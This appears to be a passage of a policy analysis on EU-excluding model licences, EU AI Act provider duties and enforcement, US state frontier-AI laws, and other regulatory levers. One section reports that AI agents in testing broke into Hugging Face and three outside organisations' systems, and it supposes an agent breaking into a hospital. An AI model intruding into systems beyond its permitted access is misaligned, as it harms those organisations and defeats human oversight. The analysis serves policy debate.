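Tencent's licence for HunyuanImage 3.0 comes much closer than Meta's to excluding the EU, because it bars use of both the model and its outputs there. But Tencent loses the European business of every company that builds on its model, whereas Meta's exemption lets American customers keep serving Europe. A developer may have to choose between letting its customers operate in Europe and limiting its own exposure to EU rules.

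MiniMax excludes the EU from its licence for H3's weights but sells access to the model there through its API. The Commission lists API access as an example of placing a model on the market. If H3 meets the definition of a general-purpose model, MiniMax is therefore already its provider in the EU, and withholding the weights does not remove a provider's duties.

Meta's clause may not be tested soon. Models that reached the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025). Meta could claim that extra time if a foreign company sold Europeans a Llama 4 product in the spring of 2025, but a Polish company that is the first to bring an excluded model to the EU market in 2026 could not.

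### Duties that need the developer's records

Whoever becomes the provider of an excluded model takes on duties that assume knowledge of how the developer trained it. A small company has only the published files to work from:

| Duty | What a small company could do |
|---|---|
| Technical records for regulators | Describe the model's size and structure and test it, but not document how the developer trained it |
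| Information for companies building on the model | Explain what it can do and how to run it |
| Copyright policy | Write one for its own data, but not check what the developer copied |
| Summary of training data | Repeat anything the developer has published |
| Extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Run safety tests and report incidents, but not protect weights that are already public |

The company could ask the developer for help, but the developer has a reason to refuse. If the developer prepares European paperwork for a European customer, it will find it harder to claim that it has excluded the European market.

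A company that retrains the model heavily could face lighter duties. If it passes the one-third threshold, it has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. The guidelines do not offer the same relief to a company that builds an excluded model into a product without changing it so, read literally, they require more from that company even though it knows less about the model.

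The penalties are also severe for a small firm. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so every company with turnover below €500 million faces the same €15 million maximum. A firm with €2 million in annual sales could in theory owe more than seven years' revenue. Such a fine is very unlikely because the Commission must keep fines proportionate, but a cautious investor would still notice the risk.

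A well-advised start-up will therefore probably choose another model, such as one from Mistral or an openly licensed Qwen model. The exclusion rule may contain models more effectively than the licences do, because Meta gains little from suing a Polish start-up, whereas the Commission can fine one. But the rule works only on companies that know which model they are using, and it does not affect the student.

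### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, says the supervisors had been very cooperative until then but now expect companies to have their documents ready.

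Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the EU sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The requests mostly concerned safety and copyright, and they are a preliminary step before any formal investigation, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Officials have not named licence exclusions as a topic of the requests.

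The first dispute about the Act's reach concerns models in testing. During the summer, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model got into three outside organisations' systems. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office has sent both companies requests about these incidents because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

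Lawyers object that the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase seems to refer to planned trials, and these break-ins were unplanned. The Commission told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that duties for the most advanced models begin with the first large training run and last until the model is retired. But Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there is no consensus on how the Act's powers apply before release, because it regulates products and its main concepts concern putting them on the market.

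If a developer keeps a model's weights and API out of the EU, an agent running on the model could still break into a hospital in Lyon. The developer can then argue that the EU AI Act never applied to the model.

In September, the European Commission's spokesman stressed that the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). None of these measures would reach copies of an open model that people already had. Coverage up to early December describes information requests, but no recalls or fines.

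Staffing may limit what the AI Office can do. In June, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The regulation that governs how it evaluates models and decides on fines is also new; it came into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The EU also amended the Act in July. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the changes took effect on 27 July. The amendments postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems by 12 or 16 months and gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement. They did not change the definitions of "provider" and "placing on the market", so the gaps in the four cases remain.

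### State laws in the United States

Three American states have passed laws regulating large AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same revenue threshold but requires reports within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect on the same day and will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

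These duties depend mainly on who trained the model and how large the company is. OpenAI could not avoid California's law by refusing to license a model to Californians. A start-up in Ohio that builds a product on the model does not become responsible for OpenAI's training records, because the company that has the records must do the reporting.

But the states have little power over developers with no American business. A laboratory in Beijing could ignore a fine from Illinois. A small company that published a very capable model would also fall below the revenue threshold. The three laws may make a model safer before release, which helps people in every country that later gets it, but none of them restricts where the weights may go.

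### Other points at which governments could act

A government that cares about a model's effects, rather than who is formally its provider, could regulate at several other points:

| Rules on | Weight file | Use of the model | Abilities by another route | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, before release | Can stop it | Can stop it, if hosted access is covered | Can limit distillation | Delays harmless models too |
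| Hosting and model-sharing companies | Slows casual downloads | Can stop most use of very large models | Little effect | Blocks some lawful users |
| Computing power | No effect | Limits use on a large scale | Slows training of rival models | Lost sales and costly enforcement |
| Particular uses | No effect | Deters some harmful uses | Covers the same uses of any model | Often comes after the harm |
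| Agreement between states | Can stop it, if enough countries join | Depends on the terms | Depends on the terms | Slow negotiation and intrusive inspection |

Rules that apply before release reach furthest because no public copies exist yet. But a rule that only prevents developers from publishing weights still lets people use the model through an API and competitors distil it. Requiring developers to fix a dangerous ability before any kind of release would deal with more of these routes to it. The government would need skilled testers, and it would sometimes hold back a model that turned out to be harmless. In the United States, it would also face the free-speech objections to licensing publication. Foreign developers could still release something similar a few months later, although the delay might be long enough to repair the software flaws the first model could exploit.

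Hosting companies are easier to regulate than their users. The EU could require them to block European access to any model without a provider, which would close much of the gap that modified copies create. The AI Act leaves the EU's general rules on online services unchanged, and these usually protect a site from liability until it knows that a particular upload is illegal. A blocking requirement would force sites to trace the origin of each upload, even when the uploader had removed the original name. Like a hosting ban in the United States, it would do little about models small enough for people to run themselves.

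Controls on computing power have a similar weakness, because the American threshold for overseas data centres still lets a customer rent enough processors to run Kimi K3. To prevent even one copy from running, the government would have to lower the threshold to about a twentieth of its current level. It would then need to check universities, hospitals and film studios that rent the same processors for ordinary work.

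Rules on use apply no matter where the weights came from. The EU added two prohibited practices that took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments. The CADE Project's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union* describes them as bans on AI systems designed to make sexual images of people without their consent, including images of children. A company that sells such a system breaks the law whether it got the model from an official page or an unlicensed copy, so regulators do not have to decide who the model's provider is.

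Enforcing these bans is mostly a job for ordinary investigators. National authorities handle many of the systems, while the AI Office handles those whose provider also made the underlying model, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). These regulators can pursue a company with an office and a bank account, but they are much less likely to catch an anonymous user abroad, and a fine cannot undo a biological attack.

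An agreement between states not to allow the publication of weights above some level of ability could do more than any state's own limits, because most leading developers are in the United States or China. But every capable developer outside the agreement would weaken it. Suppose that five remain outside and each independently has a 20% chance of publishing a comparable model within a year:

P(at least one publishes) = 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

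If only one developer were outside the treaty, the chance would be 20%. A treaty therefore has to include nearly all the countries with capable developers, but not every country in the world.

Britain has proposed something much less restrictive. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced plans to use the country's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The announced topics do not include limits on distributing weights, so the compact would not keep a model out of any territory. It could still help countries that receive models, because they would learn about dangerous flaws even if they were neither the developer's home country nor its largest market.

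Disclosure is also easier to negotiate than a ban, since no country has to give up a model it wants. A ban would need inspectors, who could look for large training runs because these require big data centres and a lot of electricity. Governments could watch the main public sites for prohibited releases. But neither inspectors nor governments would have a comparable way to find a copy that one government had quietly given to another.
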